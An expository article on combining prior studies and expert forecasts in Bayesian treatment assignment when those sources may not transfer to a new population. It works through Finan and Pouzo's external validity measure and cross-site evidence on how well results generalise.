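# Combining prior evidence that may not transfer: the external validity dilemma in Bayesian treatment assignment

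## The decision problem with several sources of evidence

Treatment assignment is the problem of deciding which of several treatments the members of a population should receive when nobody knows for certain how well each one works. It arises in medicine, public policy and marketing, and the person deciding seldom starts from nothing. There may be an experiment from another country, an analysis of local records, or the opinion of somebody who has run similar programmes. Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as data come in, has a standard way of adding such evidence to the results of a new experiment. The trouble is that evidence from elsewhere may be wrong about the population at hand. The economists Frederico Finan and Demian Pouzo, in *Reinforcing RCTs with Multiple Priors while Learning about External Validity* (2021), named this trouble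 the "external validity dilemma". (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial, an experiment in which chance decides who gets what.)

### A programme from abroad

In 1997 Mexico began paying poor families if they kept their children in school and got preventive health care. A rigorous evaluation found that poverty fell and several health and school outcomes improved. More than 52 countries have since copied the programme, according to Finan and Pouzo (2022, April version), who use it to illustrate the choice facing a government that wants to adopt a policy from elsewhere. If the government is sure that the benefits will carry over, an experiment only withholds money from families who could use it, but if it is unsure, it may do better to experiment before expanding the programme.

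*New York City's First Conditional Cash Transfer Program* (Riccio and Miller, 2016) explains why the city was unsure the Mexican findings would apply there. Poverty in Mexico was largely rural, children often left school to work in the fields, and the country had no national income support, whereas New York had urban poverty and an established safety net. The city commissioned a trial with about 4,800 families, half of whom could earn cash rewards for three years from 2007. The programme reduced the share of families at or below the federal poverty line by 12 percentage points, from 68 percent in the control group. But test results in elementary and middle school did not improve, parents did not work more, and families did not go for more annual check-ups, which most were already getting. So the Mexican findings on immediate poverty held in New York, but those on schooling and health mostly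 did not. The comparison is loose because New York tested a slightly different programme, with 22 rewards, some of them for parents' employment.

The *treatments* that an experiment compares are its *arms*. The control condition also counts as an arm, so the New York experiment had two. A family's *potential outcome* under an arm is what would happen to it in that arm. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same family, because a family either gets the offer or does not, but an experimenter can estimate the mean outcome of each arm over the whole population. The *average treatment effect* is the mean under treatment minus the mean under control.

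Suppose another city is considering the programme and has three sources of evidence: the foreign trial, an observational study of local families who already receive some cash support, and a forecast by an economist who has advised on such schemes. *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, distinguishes internal from external validity. *Internal validity* is whether a study got the effect right for the people in it. *External validity* is whether the result holds for other people, settings, versions of the treatment or outcomes. The foreign trial has strong internal validity because a lottery made the two groups alike except by chance. The local study has the right population, but families who sought support may differ in unrecorded ways from those who did not.

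A randomised study may not deserve priority if it comes from a different context. In *Learning from Experiments When Context Matters*, Pritchett and Sandefur found that, for several common policies in development economics, including microcredit and education programmes, non-experimental estimates from the right context had a smaller mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) than experimental estimates from elsewhere. Even when the populations match, an effect may change as a programme expands. EGAP gives the hypothetical example of a cash transfer that raises welfare and employment in 200 villages and is then extended to 1,000. At that size, people in the regions left out are more likely to hear of it and demand other transfers from the government, and the measured effect may shrink.

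### From evidence to a prior

In *Learning about Treatment Effects with Prior Studies*, Finan and Pouzo (2026) express each *source*, or body of earlier evidence, as a *prior*, which is a probability distribution over the mean outcome of each arm, fixed before the new data arrive. They assume this distribution is normal, so two numbers describe it. The prior mean, ζ, is the source's estimate of the mean outcome. The *conviction*, ν, is the inverse of the prior variance and can be read as a number of past observations. For a past experiment, ζ is the average outcome in the arm and ν is the number of people in it. For an expert, ζ is their best guess and ν is their degree of confidence, converted into an equivalent number of observations.

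Setting ν by counting participants gives past studies somewhat too much weight, because the count reflects only sampling error. For a trial with 5,000 foreign families, ν = 5,000 is appropriate for estimating the effect in its own country but probably too high for the importing city. Schorfheide and You (2025) used the estimates of earlier studies to predict those of later ones across many study groups, and found that the stated uncertainty matched the later results only if they assumed that the studies estimate related but not identical effects.

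The *bias* of the source is the distance between ζ and the true mean in the current population, whatever its cause. A badly confounded local study and a flawless trial from a very different country can have the same bias, and the calculations below don't depend on what caused it. Bias is a matter of degree, so on this view external validity is too.

### Adding new data

*Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (2021) considers a planner who must choose a treatment using published results from studies of other populations, with no data on the target population to check them against. The city here is better off because it can run its own experiment, in either of two ways.

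In a *fixed* randomised trial, such as the one in New York, the chance of being assigned to each arm stays the same throughout. In a *sequential* or adaptive experiment, people arrive in stages. At each stage the experimenter looks at the outcomes so far and either continues, possibly changing the share of people assigned to each arm, or stops and gives everyone who comes later the arm that looks best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a large example from India, built on a design by the economists Kasy and Sautmann. It had 17 waves and about 10,000 participants, and its arms were six strategies for recruiting people to an agricultural extension service.

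The arithmetic of belief is the same in both. Take one arm and one source. Suppose that N people have been in the arm, that their outcomes have variance 1, and that their average is m. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data for each possible value θ of the true mean. The prior is proportional to exp(−ν(θ − ζ)²/2) and the likelihood to exp(−N(m − θ)²/2). Their product is another normal curve, the *posterior*, which expresses belief after the data. Collecting the terms in θ gives its mean:

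posterior mean = (N·m + ν·ζ) / (N + ν)

The posterior precision (one over the variance) is N + ν. In effect ν earlier people, with average outcome ζ, have joined the sample.

Let N = 25 and m = 1.1, and let the foreign trial have ζ = 1.0 and ν = 100. The posterior mean is (27.5 + 100)/125 = 1.02, only 0.02 above the foreign trial's estimate, because that trial has four-fifths of the weight. Compared with using the sample alone, including the trial reduces the error from 0.10 to 0.02 if the true mean in the city is 1.0, but increases it from 0.10 to 0.18 if the true mean is 1.2. The posterior standard deviation is 0.09 in both cases, against 0.20 for the sample alone, so the estimate appears equally precise whether the foreign trial is right or wrong about the city.

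None of this requires outcomes to be normally distributed. Finan and Pouzo use the normal distribution as a working model, but the estimate still approaches the true mean as data accumulate, since a sample average is an unbiased estimate of the mean under very general conditions.

### The dilemma and its two errors

The rule handles one source of prior evidence, but the city has three. Suppose the local study has ζ = 1.4 and ν = 50, and the economist has ζ = 1.2 and ν = 10. With the same 25 observations, the posterior means are 1.02 for the foreign trial, 1.30 for the local study and 1.13 for the economist. The unweighted average of the three is 1.15. Pooling all the evidence as if it came from one sample gives 1.13, or 1.03 without the local study. The rule gives no basis for choosing among these estimates.

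Finan and Pouzo describe a dilemma for a decision-maker with several sources of evidence. If a source extrapolates to the current population, it holds relevant information and she should use it. If it does not, it may lead her to the wrong decision, "at least in finite samples". She therefore has to decide which sources to use and how to combine them without knowing any source's bias, which depends on the mean she is trying to learn. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on their paper, the econometrician Toru Kitagawa sorts the available answers into three families. In the first, the decision-maker places a prior over the priors and updates it using Bayes' rule. Finan and Pouzo take this approach, weighting each source by its fit to the new data. In the second, she uses data to select a single prior. In the third, she updates every prior separately and chooses the action whose worst result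 is least bad.

Any method can go wrong by *wrong inclusion*, relying on a source that does not transfer, or by *wrong exclusion*, discarding one that does. Suppose the city knows from its records that the mean outcome without the programme is 1.0, and the true mean with it is 1.3, so the programme is worth having. A foreign trial has ζ = 0.8 and ν = 100. The city tries the programme on 25 people, whose outcomes average exactly 1.3. Including the foreign trial gives an estimate of (32.5 + 80)/125 = 0.90, so the city rejects a good programme even though its own sample mean equals the true mean. It would need 67 people with that same average for the estimate to exceed 1.0.

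Now suppose the foreign trial is right, with ζ = 1.3, but a cautious official ignores it. An average over 25 people has a standard deviation of 0.2, so about 7 percent of the time it will fall below 1.0 and lead the city to the wrong decision. With the trial included, the sample average would have to fall below −0.2 to cause the same error, which practically never happens. More commonly, wrongly excluding the trial causes delay, because the city needs 125 people to reach the precision it could have had with 25.

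Unlimited data would eliminate both errors. The source's share of the estimate is ν/(N + ν), so with ν = 100 it falls from 80 percent at N = 25 to 1 percent at N = 9,900. By then a wrong source hardly moves the estimate, and a right one adds little useful information. Real experiments stop long before that, and earlier studies are often at least as large as the new one. If the source is as large as the experiment, its share is one half, regardless of their size. Finan and Pouzo emphasize this problem, arguing that the usual large-sample theory, which holds ν fixed while N grows without limit, can mislead in multi-site trials, successive pilots and phased rollouts.

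In their simulations with 25 observations in an arm, the absolute error multiplied by the square root of N averages about 0.8 for the plain sample mean. With an unbiased source worth half as many observations as the arm, their weighted average reduced this scaled error to 0.622. With a source of the same size that was wrong by a full standard deviation, it was 0.879, against 0.818 for the sample mean in those runs. The loss was small because the weighting discounted most of the biased source. Applying the updating rule to that source at face value would have given an error of about 1.67.

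More time does not help if the policymaker never assigns one of the treatments. Suppose, as Finan and Pouzo do in a footnote, that she knows treatment A has an average effect of zero and wrongly believes that treatment B does harm. If she always assigns the treatment that looks best, she never assigns B, so N stays at zero for that arm and the mistaken prior keeps its full weight. This can happen in a sequential experiment but not in a fixed trial, which is why sequential designs usually include some *exploration*, meaning that they sometimes assign arms that do not look best in order to learn about them.

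### What the decision-maker wants

How much either error matters depends on the purpose of the experiment. Finan and Pouzo judge their procedure by how fast the estimates approach the true means, how often the experiment ends with the wrong arm, and the average outcome that people receive. A procedure can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If the foreign trial in the first numerical example is off by 0.2 for both arms, the estimates are poor but the ranking, and hence the choice, is unaffected. The Indian experiment was meant to inform the policy chosen afterwards, so its design assigned at most half of each wave to the leading option. Participants did somewhat worse on average than they might have, but the experimenters kept enough observations on the other options to tell them apart.

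*Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments* (You, 2026) shows how much the best design can depend on the experiment's aim, even when the evidence is the same. The paper treats each of the 79 schools in Project STAR, a trial of small school classes in Tennessee, as a prior study and designs a new experiment in which at most 30 percent of pupils can have a small class. The design that does the most good during the experiment puts 95 percent of non-white pupils from poor families into small classes, because their expected gain is largest, and 5 percent of white pupils, rich or poor. The design for accurate estimates has far less extreme shares, because each group needs enough pupils in both kinds of class. In the design for the best policy decision afterwards, using the prior evidence most increases the share of non-white pupils from better-off families, a small group whose expected benefit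 is moderate and very uncertain. Their share in small classes rises from 15 percent in a design that ignores the earlier schools to about a third.

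## What makes a source externally valid

The city's three sources probably all miss the true mean by some amount, and before weighting them it helps to say what would make one better than another. Finan and Pouzo have given two formal answers since 2022. Both depart from the usual yes-or-no question of whether a study applies here.

### Valid or invalid

The textbook definition of external validity, which *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) takes from Shadish, Cook and Campbell, is "the extent to which a causal relationship holds" elsewhere. This suggests a matter of degree, but some formal treatments class a source as either valid or not. Under the strict version in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), a decision-maker may regard a study's data as externally valid if she considers herself exchangeable with its subjects, meaning that her expectations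 would stay the same if she swapped places with any of them before treatment. The paper calls arguments for this judgement "somewhat speculative" and hard to back with evidence.

On the yes-or-no view, a source is externally valid if its bias is zero and invalid otherwise. *CARB* (2026), a method for adding outside control groups to a clinical trial, assumes that each outside group either has the same response rate as the trial's own control group or does not. With three outside groups there are eight possible combinations, and the method averages over them because nobody knows which is true.

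Zero bias is a harsh standard because a source that is off by 0.01 fails it along with one that is off by a full standard deviation, although the first would improve almost any estimate. The standard is also too easy in one respect, because it ignores the source's uncertainty. Suppose an economist guesses that the mean is 1.3 but would not have been surprised by anything from −1 to 3. If the mean is in fact 1.3, her forecast has no bias, but it gives the city almost no information.

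### Distance from the truth

The April 2022 version of Finan and Pouzo replaces the bias with a distance between probability distributions, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. Let p be the true distribution of outcomes in an arm and p_θ a candidate with mean θ. For a single outcome Y, the logarithm of p(Y)/p_θ(Y) is the evidence which that outcome provides for the truth over the candidate. The divergence is the average of this quantity over outcomes drawn from the true distribution:

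KL(θ) = E[log(p(Y)/p_θ(Y))]

The divergence is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. If both are normal with variance 1, it equals half the squared difference between their means. With a true mean of 1.3 and a candidate mean of 1.1, the divergence is 0.02 per observation, so after a hundred observations the likelihood ratio in favour of the true mean is typically e², or about 7.

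A source is externally invalid, on this definition, if its prior rules out every distribution that matches the truth. Its degree of invalidity is the smallest divergence between the truth and any distribution the prior does not rule out. If the true mean is 1.3, an official who is certain that it lies between 0.8 and 1.1 has an invalidity of 0.02, because the nearest value he allows is 1.1. A colleague who is certain that the mean is exactly 0.9 has an invalidity of 0.08. For anyone who, like the colleague, is certain of a single value, the measure is half the squared bias. The measure separates valid from invalid sources, as a yes-or-no test would, and also ranks the invalid ones.

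The definition cannot rank sources under the normal priors that Finan and Pouzo use. A normal density is positive everywhere, so a normal prior rules out no value of the mean. The foreign trial with ζ = 0.8 and ν = 100 gives some density, however small, to a true mean of 1.3, and so would a source with ζ = 50. If outcomes are normal, all such sources are therefore equally valid. If outcomes are skewed, as donations or incomes are, no normal candidate matches the truth and all the sources are equally invalid. The 2022 paper acknowledges this limitation in both cases.

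### The degree of external validity

In the September 2024 version, Finan and Pouzo define the *degree of external validity* of a source for a given arm as

EV = −ν·bias² + log ν

where log is the natural logarithm. The first term contains what they call the source's *stubbornness*, its bias multiplied by the square root of its conviction. Since the prior's standard deviation is 1/√ν, stubbornness is the number of prior standard deviations between the source's estimate and the truth. A trial with ν = 100 that is off by 0.1 has a stubbornness of 1. If ν were 1,000, the same error would give a stubbornness of 3.2. EV is therefore log ν minus the square of stubbornness.

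Apart from a constant, EV is twice the logarithm of the prior's density at the true mean. Of two sources, the one whose prior gave more density to the true mean has the higher EV. With enough data, a source's posterior weight is proportional to e raised to the power EV/2. Like the bias, EV is unknown before the new data arrive.

Here are some values, with bias measured in standard deviations of the outcome:

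| Bias | ν = 1 | ν = 10 | ν = 100 | ν = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 2.2 | 3.6 | −3.1 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 1.4 | −4.4 | −83 |
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.7 | −95 | −993 |

More conviction always raises EV when a source has no bias, but only up to a point when it has some. The derivative of EV with respect to ν is 1/ν − bias², which is zero at ν = 1/bias². For a bias of 0.1, the peak is at ν = 100, where stubbornness equals 1, so a source that is wrong by 0.1 scores best if its prior standard deviation is also 0.1. A source counts as externally valid without qualification only if it has zero stubbornness and infinite conviction, which means its prior puts all its probability on exactly the right number.

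The formula assumes that outcomes have a variance of 1, so the bias has to be expressed in standard deviations of the outcome. Suppose the outcome is whether a family enrols, and 5 percent do. The standard deviation is then about 0.22. If a past trial with 1,000 people is wrong by 3 percentage points, its EV is about −12 once the bias is divided by 0.22. An analyst who forgets to divide would get an EV of 6 and mistake the trial for an excellent source.

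### A slightly wrong source above a correct one

In the table, a source with a bias of 0.1 and ν = 100 scores 3.6, while an unbiased but vague source with ν = 1 scores 0. The biased source scores higher until its ν reaches about 650. Many readers will find this odd, but Finan and Pouzo show a case of this kind and accept it.

For estimation, it is right to rank the slightly wrong source above the vague one. Suppose the city has 25 people in the arm. The typical error of the posterior mean (the square root of its mean squared error) is 0.09 with the slightly wrong source and 0.19 with the vague source, which is hardly better than the 0.20 from the sample alone. The name "external validity" is still open to objection, because it ordinarily describes a finding that carries over, and a vague guess contains no finding. EV measures how good a source's stated belief is, which combines its accuracy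 with its information.

The ranking can also place a useful source too low. The source with a bias of 0.1 and ν = 1,000 scores −3.1, below the vague one, but with 25 people it gives a typical error of only 0.10. An experiment that small has a sampling error larger than 0.1, so it cannot detect the bias. Finan and Pouzo (2026) replace ν in the formula with ν/(1 + ν/N), which cannot exceed N, the number of people in the arm. At N = 25, the source's score becomes about 3, which reflects its usefulness at that sample size.

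A drawback of the change is that a source's external validity now depends on how many people the city recruits. That makes little sense if external validity is a relation between two populations. It makes more sense as a statement about what an experiment of a given size can distinguish from the truth. Even then, a source can score higher when the estimate based on it is worse. Once the arm has more than about 120 people, the estimate based on the ν = 1,000 source is worse than the one based on the vague source, but the ν = 1,000 source scores higher until the arm has about 1,800. With 1,000 people, for example, the typical error is 0.052 with the ν = 1,000 source and 0.032 with the vague source, while their scores are 1.2 and 0.

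The 2026 paper also states that biased sources score below zero and get worse as their precision rises. This holds in its large-sample theory, where ν grows without limit and the bias stays fixed, but the table shows that it is false for small biases and ordinary sample sizes.

### The right effect on the wrong baseline

Finan and Pouzo calculate external validity separately for each arm, but the textbook definition concerns a causal relationship, which is a difference between arms. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* traces most worries about external validity to effects that vary between groups. A source can be right about the effect even if it is wrong about the outcome levels. For example, people in the foreign trial may be poorer than those in the city under both arms but gain just as much from the programme.

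This happened in the 2022 paper's simulation, which uses data from a charity's fundraising letters. Some letters offered a matching grant from the Gates Foundation. Among people who gave, the mean logarithm of the gift was 3.34 without the offer and 3.56 with it, a difference of 0.22. One source was a 2005 trial of a matching grant for a different organisation, with means of 3.42 and 3.44. The effect there was almost zero, but both means were close to the true ones. The other source was a companion experiment on different donors, with means of 3.11 and 3.27. Its effect of 0.16 was much closer to the true 0.22, but both means were too low.

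The 2005 trial received average posterior weights of 0.65 for the control arm and 0.87 for the treatment arm, compared with 0.31 and 0.01 for the companion experiment. The procedure therefore relied mainly on the source with the worse estimate of the effect. The difference in weights is larger for the treatment arm because the simulated experiments assigned treatment more often than control.

Defining the sources by their effects would reverse their order. The variance of a difference between two independent means is the sum of their variances. The 2005 trial's conviction about the effect is therefore 1/(1/782 + 1/252), or about 190, and the companion experiment's is about 125. The bias is 0.20 for the 2005 trial and 0.06 for the companion experiment. With these values, the same EV formula gives about −2.5 for the 2005 trial and 4.4 for the companion experiment.

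That does not settle which source the charity should trust. Both groups in the companion experiment were offered a match, and the treatment was naming the Gates Foundation as the donor. Any resemblance between its effect and the true one may be a coincidence. But a charity deciding whether to mention a grant needs to know the difference between the two arms' means, and should at least judge its sources on that difference. Finan and Pouzo describe modeling each arm separately as innocuous when the aim is to learn each arm's mean. It is not innocuous for judging sources, because separate priors cannot represent the belief of someone unsure of the baseline but fairly sure of the effect. A joint prior over both arms can, if the two means are positively correlated.

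The direction of the bias also matters, but EV does not measure it. Suppose the true means are 1.0 and 1.3, and a source with ν = 250 is off by 0.3 in each arm. If it underestimates the worse arm and overestimates the better one, it exaggerates the benefit but still favours the right arm. If the errors run the other way, it favours the wrong arm. EV is −17 in both cases. In the 2024 simulations, a policymaker who relied only on the source with the reversed ranking almost always ended with the wrong arm. For errors in the harmless direction, the paper's upper limit on the chance of a mistake is the same as for unbiased sources. *B-CALM* (2026), a method for combining a randomised trial with an observational study, proposes as future work a prior that penalises errors in the direction that would change the recommendation. Such a prior would suit the city's purpose better than EV does, although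 the city does not know in advance which direction is harmful.

### A past trial's own sampling error

Even if the foreign population were identical to the city's, the foreign trial's bias would almost never be exactly zero, because its average comes from a finite sample. A test that required zero bias would therefore reject nearly every trial. With 100 people in an arm, the average misses the true mean by about 0.1. The slightly wrong source discussed above has the same bias, so it looks like an ordinary trial from an identical population. For a trial from an identical population, the expected value of ν·bias² is 1, whatever the trial's size, and the expected EV is log ν − 1.

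The 2026 paper treats the sources' estimates as fixed numbers, and its main theorem gives faster learning when at least one source has exactly zero bias. If that source is as large as the current experiment, the predicted error falls by half. But a real trial's estimate has sampling error too. Pooling two equally large samples from the same population doubles the number of observations, which divides the typical error by √2, a reduction of 29 percent. The paper's simulations set the unbiased source's estimate exactly at the true mean, so they also show more improvement than a real trial could offer.

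The ranking is more reliable. As a trial from a matching population grows, its bias shrinks at the same rate as its prior standard deviation, so its stubbornness stays around 1 and its EV rises. If the population doesn't match, the bias converges to a positive value and EV eventually falls.

### Confounding and a different population

The local study has a different weakness, *confounding*. The families who sought support may be more determined than others, and would then do better with or without the money. This is a failure of internal validity. Shadish, Cook and Campbell argue that internal validity comes first and that a causal study without it has little value. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* contrasts this position with the view of a few researchers, including Manski, who see no reason to rank internal validity above external validity. EV is in effect consistent with Manski's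 view, since it does not depend on what caused a bias.

That is correct if the city only wants a good estimate of this year's mean. But the cause of the bias still matters for two reasons. First, it determines whether an analyst can correct the bias. If the foreign families are simply younger, she can reweight them to match the city's ages, but she can't reweight for determination if nobody recorded it. Second, errors can cancel. Suppose determined families raise the local study's average by 0.2 and a recession during the study lowers it by 0.2. The study's bias is zero, and comparing outcomes would not reveal a problem. In a second study after the recession, the confounding would remain and the bias would be 0.2.

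*Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026) addresses this kind of coincidence by judging sources on more than whether their outcomes agree. Before borrowing from an outside control group, the analyst classifies it as qualified, repairable or not qualified. The analysis includes a qualified group as it is and a repairable group after correction. If the group is not qualified, the analysis uses the randomised trial alone. The method depends on the analyst's knowledge of how each source came about, which EV does not use. But it also brings back a yes-or-no judgement at the start, which risks excluding a flawed source that happens to be accurate enough to help.

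### How much conviction to assign

The city has to choose ν for each source before it sees any data. For a past trial, Finan and Pouzo's head count covers only the relevant subgroup if the city is estimating separate means for, say, single parents. The head count is appropriate only if people's outcomes are independent. In a trial that assigned whole villages, neighbours tend to have similar outcomes, so 5,000 families in 100 villages may provide less information than 1,000 independent ones. It is safer to calculate the equivalent number of independent observations from the published standard error of the arm's mean, by dividing the standard deviation of the outcome by that standard error and squaring the result.

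An observational study needs a further reduction. Its sampling error shrinks as it grows, but its confounding does not. *B-CALM* handles this by giving the study's bias a prior of its own, with a mean and a scale. In the simplest version, if the analyst thinks the bias could go either way with a standard deviation of s, the variances add:

1/ν = 1/n + s²

For a study of 5,000 families with s = 0.1, ν is 98. However large the study, ν cannot exceed 1/s², which is 100 when s is 0.1 and 25 when s is 0.2. If the analyst expects the confounding to run in one direction, she should also shift the prior mean. The same formula applies to a trial from abroad, where s is how much the true mean varies between places. Choosing s is difficult because the analyst cannot tell from the local study alone how confounded it is.

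*CARB* avoids the choice by capping the size of an outside control group. When the group comes only as a published summary, the method keeps the reported response rate but counts the group as no larger than the trial's own control group. In the city's experiment, a foreign control group of 5,000 would count as 25 people, the size of the city's own control group, and so have half the weight in the estimate. The cap keeps a large source from overwhelming a small experiment, but it treats an excellent large trial the same as a dubious one.

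For an expert, the width of a stated interval gives ν. If the economist is 95 percent sure that the mean lies within 0.2 of her guess, her standard deviation is about 0.1 and her ν is 100. If she is that sure only that it lies within 0.6, her ν is about 11. Because ν depends on the inverse square of the interval's width, an overconfident expert whose intervals are half as wide as they should be has a ν four times too high.

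Overstating ν does more damage than understating it. For a source with a bias of 0.1, the best value is 100. Using 10 lowers EV from 3.6 to 2.2, but using 1,000 lowers it to −3.1. The practical effect depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose the city enters its local study at ν = 5,000 when 100 would be right. In a very large experiment, EV is about −41, and the city loses a source that was accurate enough to be useful. An experiment with 25 people provides too few data to detect the error, so the city keeps relying on the source, and the experiment contributes only 0.5 percent of the source's posterior mean.

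As a safeguard, Finan and Pouzo recommend including diffuse versions of the sources. In the charity simulation, they entered each past trial twice, once with ν equal to its sample size and once with ν = 0.01, so that the policymaker could reject an overly stubborn prior sooner. But ν = 0.01 can be too low for a small experiment. Suppose the local study has ν = 5,000 and a large bias of 0.5, and the city has 25 people in the arm. By the 2026 formula, the study scores about −3.0 and its diffuse copy −4.6, so the badly wrong source still scores higher. A copy with ν = 1 would score −0.3, which is higher than the study's score.

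## How often past studies and expert forecasts transfer

To use the formula 1/ν = 1/n + s², the city needs a value for s, the typical gap between the truth in a source's original setting and the truth in the city. It cannot observe that gap for its own sources in advance, but economists have measured how much the results of similar programmes differ between places, and the city can use those differences as a base rate.

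### Past experiments

The largest comparison is Eva Vivalt's *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2019), which used 635 evaluations, 474 of them randomised, of 20 types of development programme, such as bed nets, school meals and microfinance. Vivalt grouped the results by programme and outcome and estimated how well each group predicts the result of a similar study elsewhere. In the median group, the prediction had the right sign 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss, and its typical error was 2.15 times the mean effect. The published version, Vivalt (2020), lowered the first figure to 61 percent and raised the error to about 2.49 times the mean effect, according to Collins in *Generalisability*, part of an online guide to trial design.

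In the 2019 results, predictability varied widely around the median. The sign of the effect was predictable at least 90 percent of the time for the effects of bed nets on malaria, text-message reminders on attendance, and conditional cash transfers on school enrolment. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial training, predictions of the sign were only slightly better than chance.

A programme's effect may differ in size between settings even when its sign is the same. Across 36 studies of cash transfers and enrolment, Vivalt attributes 4 percent of the variation in results to sampling error and the rest to real differences between settings. For all programmes together, sampling error accounts for 9 percent.

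These shares imply that a past trial's conviction should be discounted when its estimate is used in another setting. Let e be the trial's standard error and τ² the variance of the true effect between settings. The true effects in the trial's setting and in the city each differ from the average by an amount with variance τ², so the error from using the trial's estimate in the city has variance e² + 2τ². Conviction based on the trial's head count allows only for e², so it should be multiplied by e²/(e² + 2τ²). If w is sampling error's share of the variation, e²/(e² + τ²), this multiplier equals w/(2 − w). With w at 9 percent, a trial of typical size keeps about 5 percent of its conviction.

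Results from microcredit trials seem to transfer better. In *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, Meager (2019) reanalysed household data from seven randomised trials in Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines. Interest rates on the loans ranged from 12 percent a year in Ethiopia to 100 percent in Mexico. She used a hierarchical model, which treats each country's true effect as a draw from a common distribution and separates variation in those effects from sampling error. Averaged over six outcomes and three measures, sampling error made up about 60 percent of the variation in estimated effects across trials. The table uses only the measure that corresponds to w.

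| Results compared | Sampling error's share (w) | Conviction that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Vivalt, all programmes | 9% | 5% |
| Vivalt, cash transfers and enrolment | 4% | 2% |
| Meager, profit, revenue, expenditure, consumption | 50% | 33% |
| Meager, consumer durables | 30% | 18% |
| Meager, "temptation" goods | 20% | 11% |
| Meager, control-group means | about 0 | about 0 |

The percentages depend on how precise the studies were. Household profits vary a lot, so the microcredit trials had large standard errors, and a third of the information in a noisy trial may be less than a twentieth of the information in a precise one. Still, the percentages show how much a head count can overstate the information a foreign trial provides.

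The figure for control-group means is another reason for the city to enter the foreign trial as an estimate of the effect. Without microcredit, profits and spending differ so much between the seven countries that a foreign control group provides almost no information about their local levels. The effects of microcredit are much more similar across the countries.

Meager's conclusion that the trials have reasonable external validity and Vivalt's finding on the sign of microfinance effects can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Meager estimates that the average effect on profit is about $7 per household every two weeks, compared with a control-group mean of about $95, and the 95 percent interval includes zero. With an average so close to zero, modest differences between countries are enough to change the sign. Getting the sign wrong matters little when the true effect is that small.

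Rachel Glennerster, another development economist, thinks generalisability is much less of a problem than Vivalt does and was not convinced by how Vivalt measured it, according to the forum thread *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?* In the same thread, Vivalt resisted reducing generalisability to one number and said she now focuses on τ². This is also the most useful quantity for the city because, unlike w, it does not depend on the size of the past studies.

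### Which places resemble each other

A single τ² treats all foreign settings as equally distant, but some are closer than others. The IGC, a research centre on economic growth, describes a natural experiment repeated with census data from more than 60 countries over 50 years. Researchers estimated how much more likely a mother is to have a third child if her first two are of the same sex. The effect ranged from slightly below zero to 0.15. When two places differed by one standard deviation in education, predicting the effect in one from the other gave an error of about 0.05, roughly as large as the overall effect. A similar gap in income per head had the same result. Geographic distance made little difference. A neighbouring country in the same year was a better guide than the same country at an earlier census, so an old local study may not be a better guide for the city than a recent one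 from a similar place.

Vivalt also found that government programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or non-governmental organisations, even after controlling for sample size. A city that plans to run its own scheme should therefore lower the prior mean it takes from a charity's pilot.

In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) set aside one country's results from Meager's data and used the other six countries to predict the effect of microcredit on household revenue there. They let the effect depend on nine terms, made up of the type of promotion, the interest rate, the loan size, and squares and interactions of these. Six countries allow only five independent comparisons, so the effects of at least four combinations of the terms remain unknown. Surveying more households in the same countries would not help. Boyarsky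 and colleagues therefore added assumptions and calculated the range of effects consistent with both the assumptions and the data.

Trials in Bosnia and Morocco estimated nearly the same effect, 79.8 and 80.9 units of revenue. The predicted range for Bosnia was 37.1 to 127.3, which contains the trial's estimate. For Morocco it was −1,653 to 4,763, which is too wide to be useful. Lending conditions, which could be compared before anyone looked at the outcomes, explain much of why Morocco's range was so wide. About 89 percent of the difference between Morocco's conditions and the average of its six sources lay in directions in which those sources did not vary, compared with 46 percent for Bosnia.

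The success in Bosnia is weak evidence that microcredit results transfer. It depends on assuming that no squared or interaction term is larger than any direct one, which cut the width of the range from about 4,390 units to 90. A milder version, which compares each interaction only with its own components, leaves the sign undetermined, as does removing any one of the six countries. In four of seven ways of splitting the data for estimation, no set of coefficients satisfied all the assumptions, and allowing for sampling error widened the range to between −1,070 and 1,407. The comparison of lending conditions is more useful to the city, which could make a similar comparison for its foreign trial and assign a lower ν if the city's circumstances fall outside what the past studies covered.

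Meager's model gives narrower predictions because it assumes that nobody could say, before seeing the results, which country's effect would be larger. She leaves each policymaker to judge whether this assumption holds for a new place. It may not hold for somebody who knows that Morocco's loans were unusual.

Published results can also be wrong about their own populations. In a 2022 study that Collins quotes, DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 trials by two American "nudge units" with similar trials in academic journals. Nudge units are teams that test small changes in how agencies present choices. The average increase in take-up was 1.4 percentage points in the units' trials and 8.7 in the journals. Selective publication explained about 70 percent of the difference. In economics more widely, Gechert et al. found that in 17 of 24 meta-analyses the corrected effect was much closer to zero than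 commonly thought, or had the opposite sign.

The direction of an effect seems to be more reliable within a study's own setting. In *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) adjusted for publication bias across several fields and found that statistically significant results usually have the right direction, although many would fail to replicate. So the city should usually move a published trial's estimated effect towards zero as well as reduce its conviction.

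### Local observational studies

Pritchett and Sandefur argue for non-experimental evidence from the right context in migration as well as in microcredit and education. They found that its advantage in mean squared error shrank as experiments elsewhere accumulated, though they say it may not reverse.

Pritchett (2021), in *Let's Take the Con Out of Randomized Control Trials in Development*, explains the logic with men's heights. Suppose every man overstates his height by one inch, and true heights have a standard deviation of three inches. Believing each man gives an error of one inch, while using the correctly measured national average instead gives a typical error of three inches.

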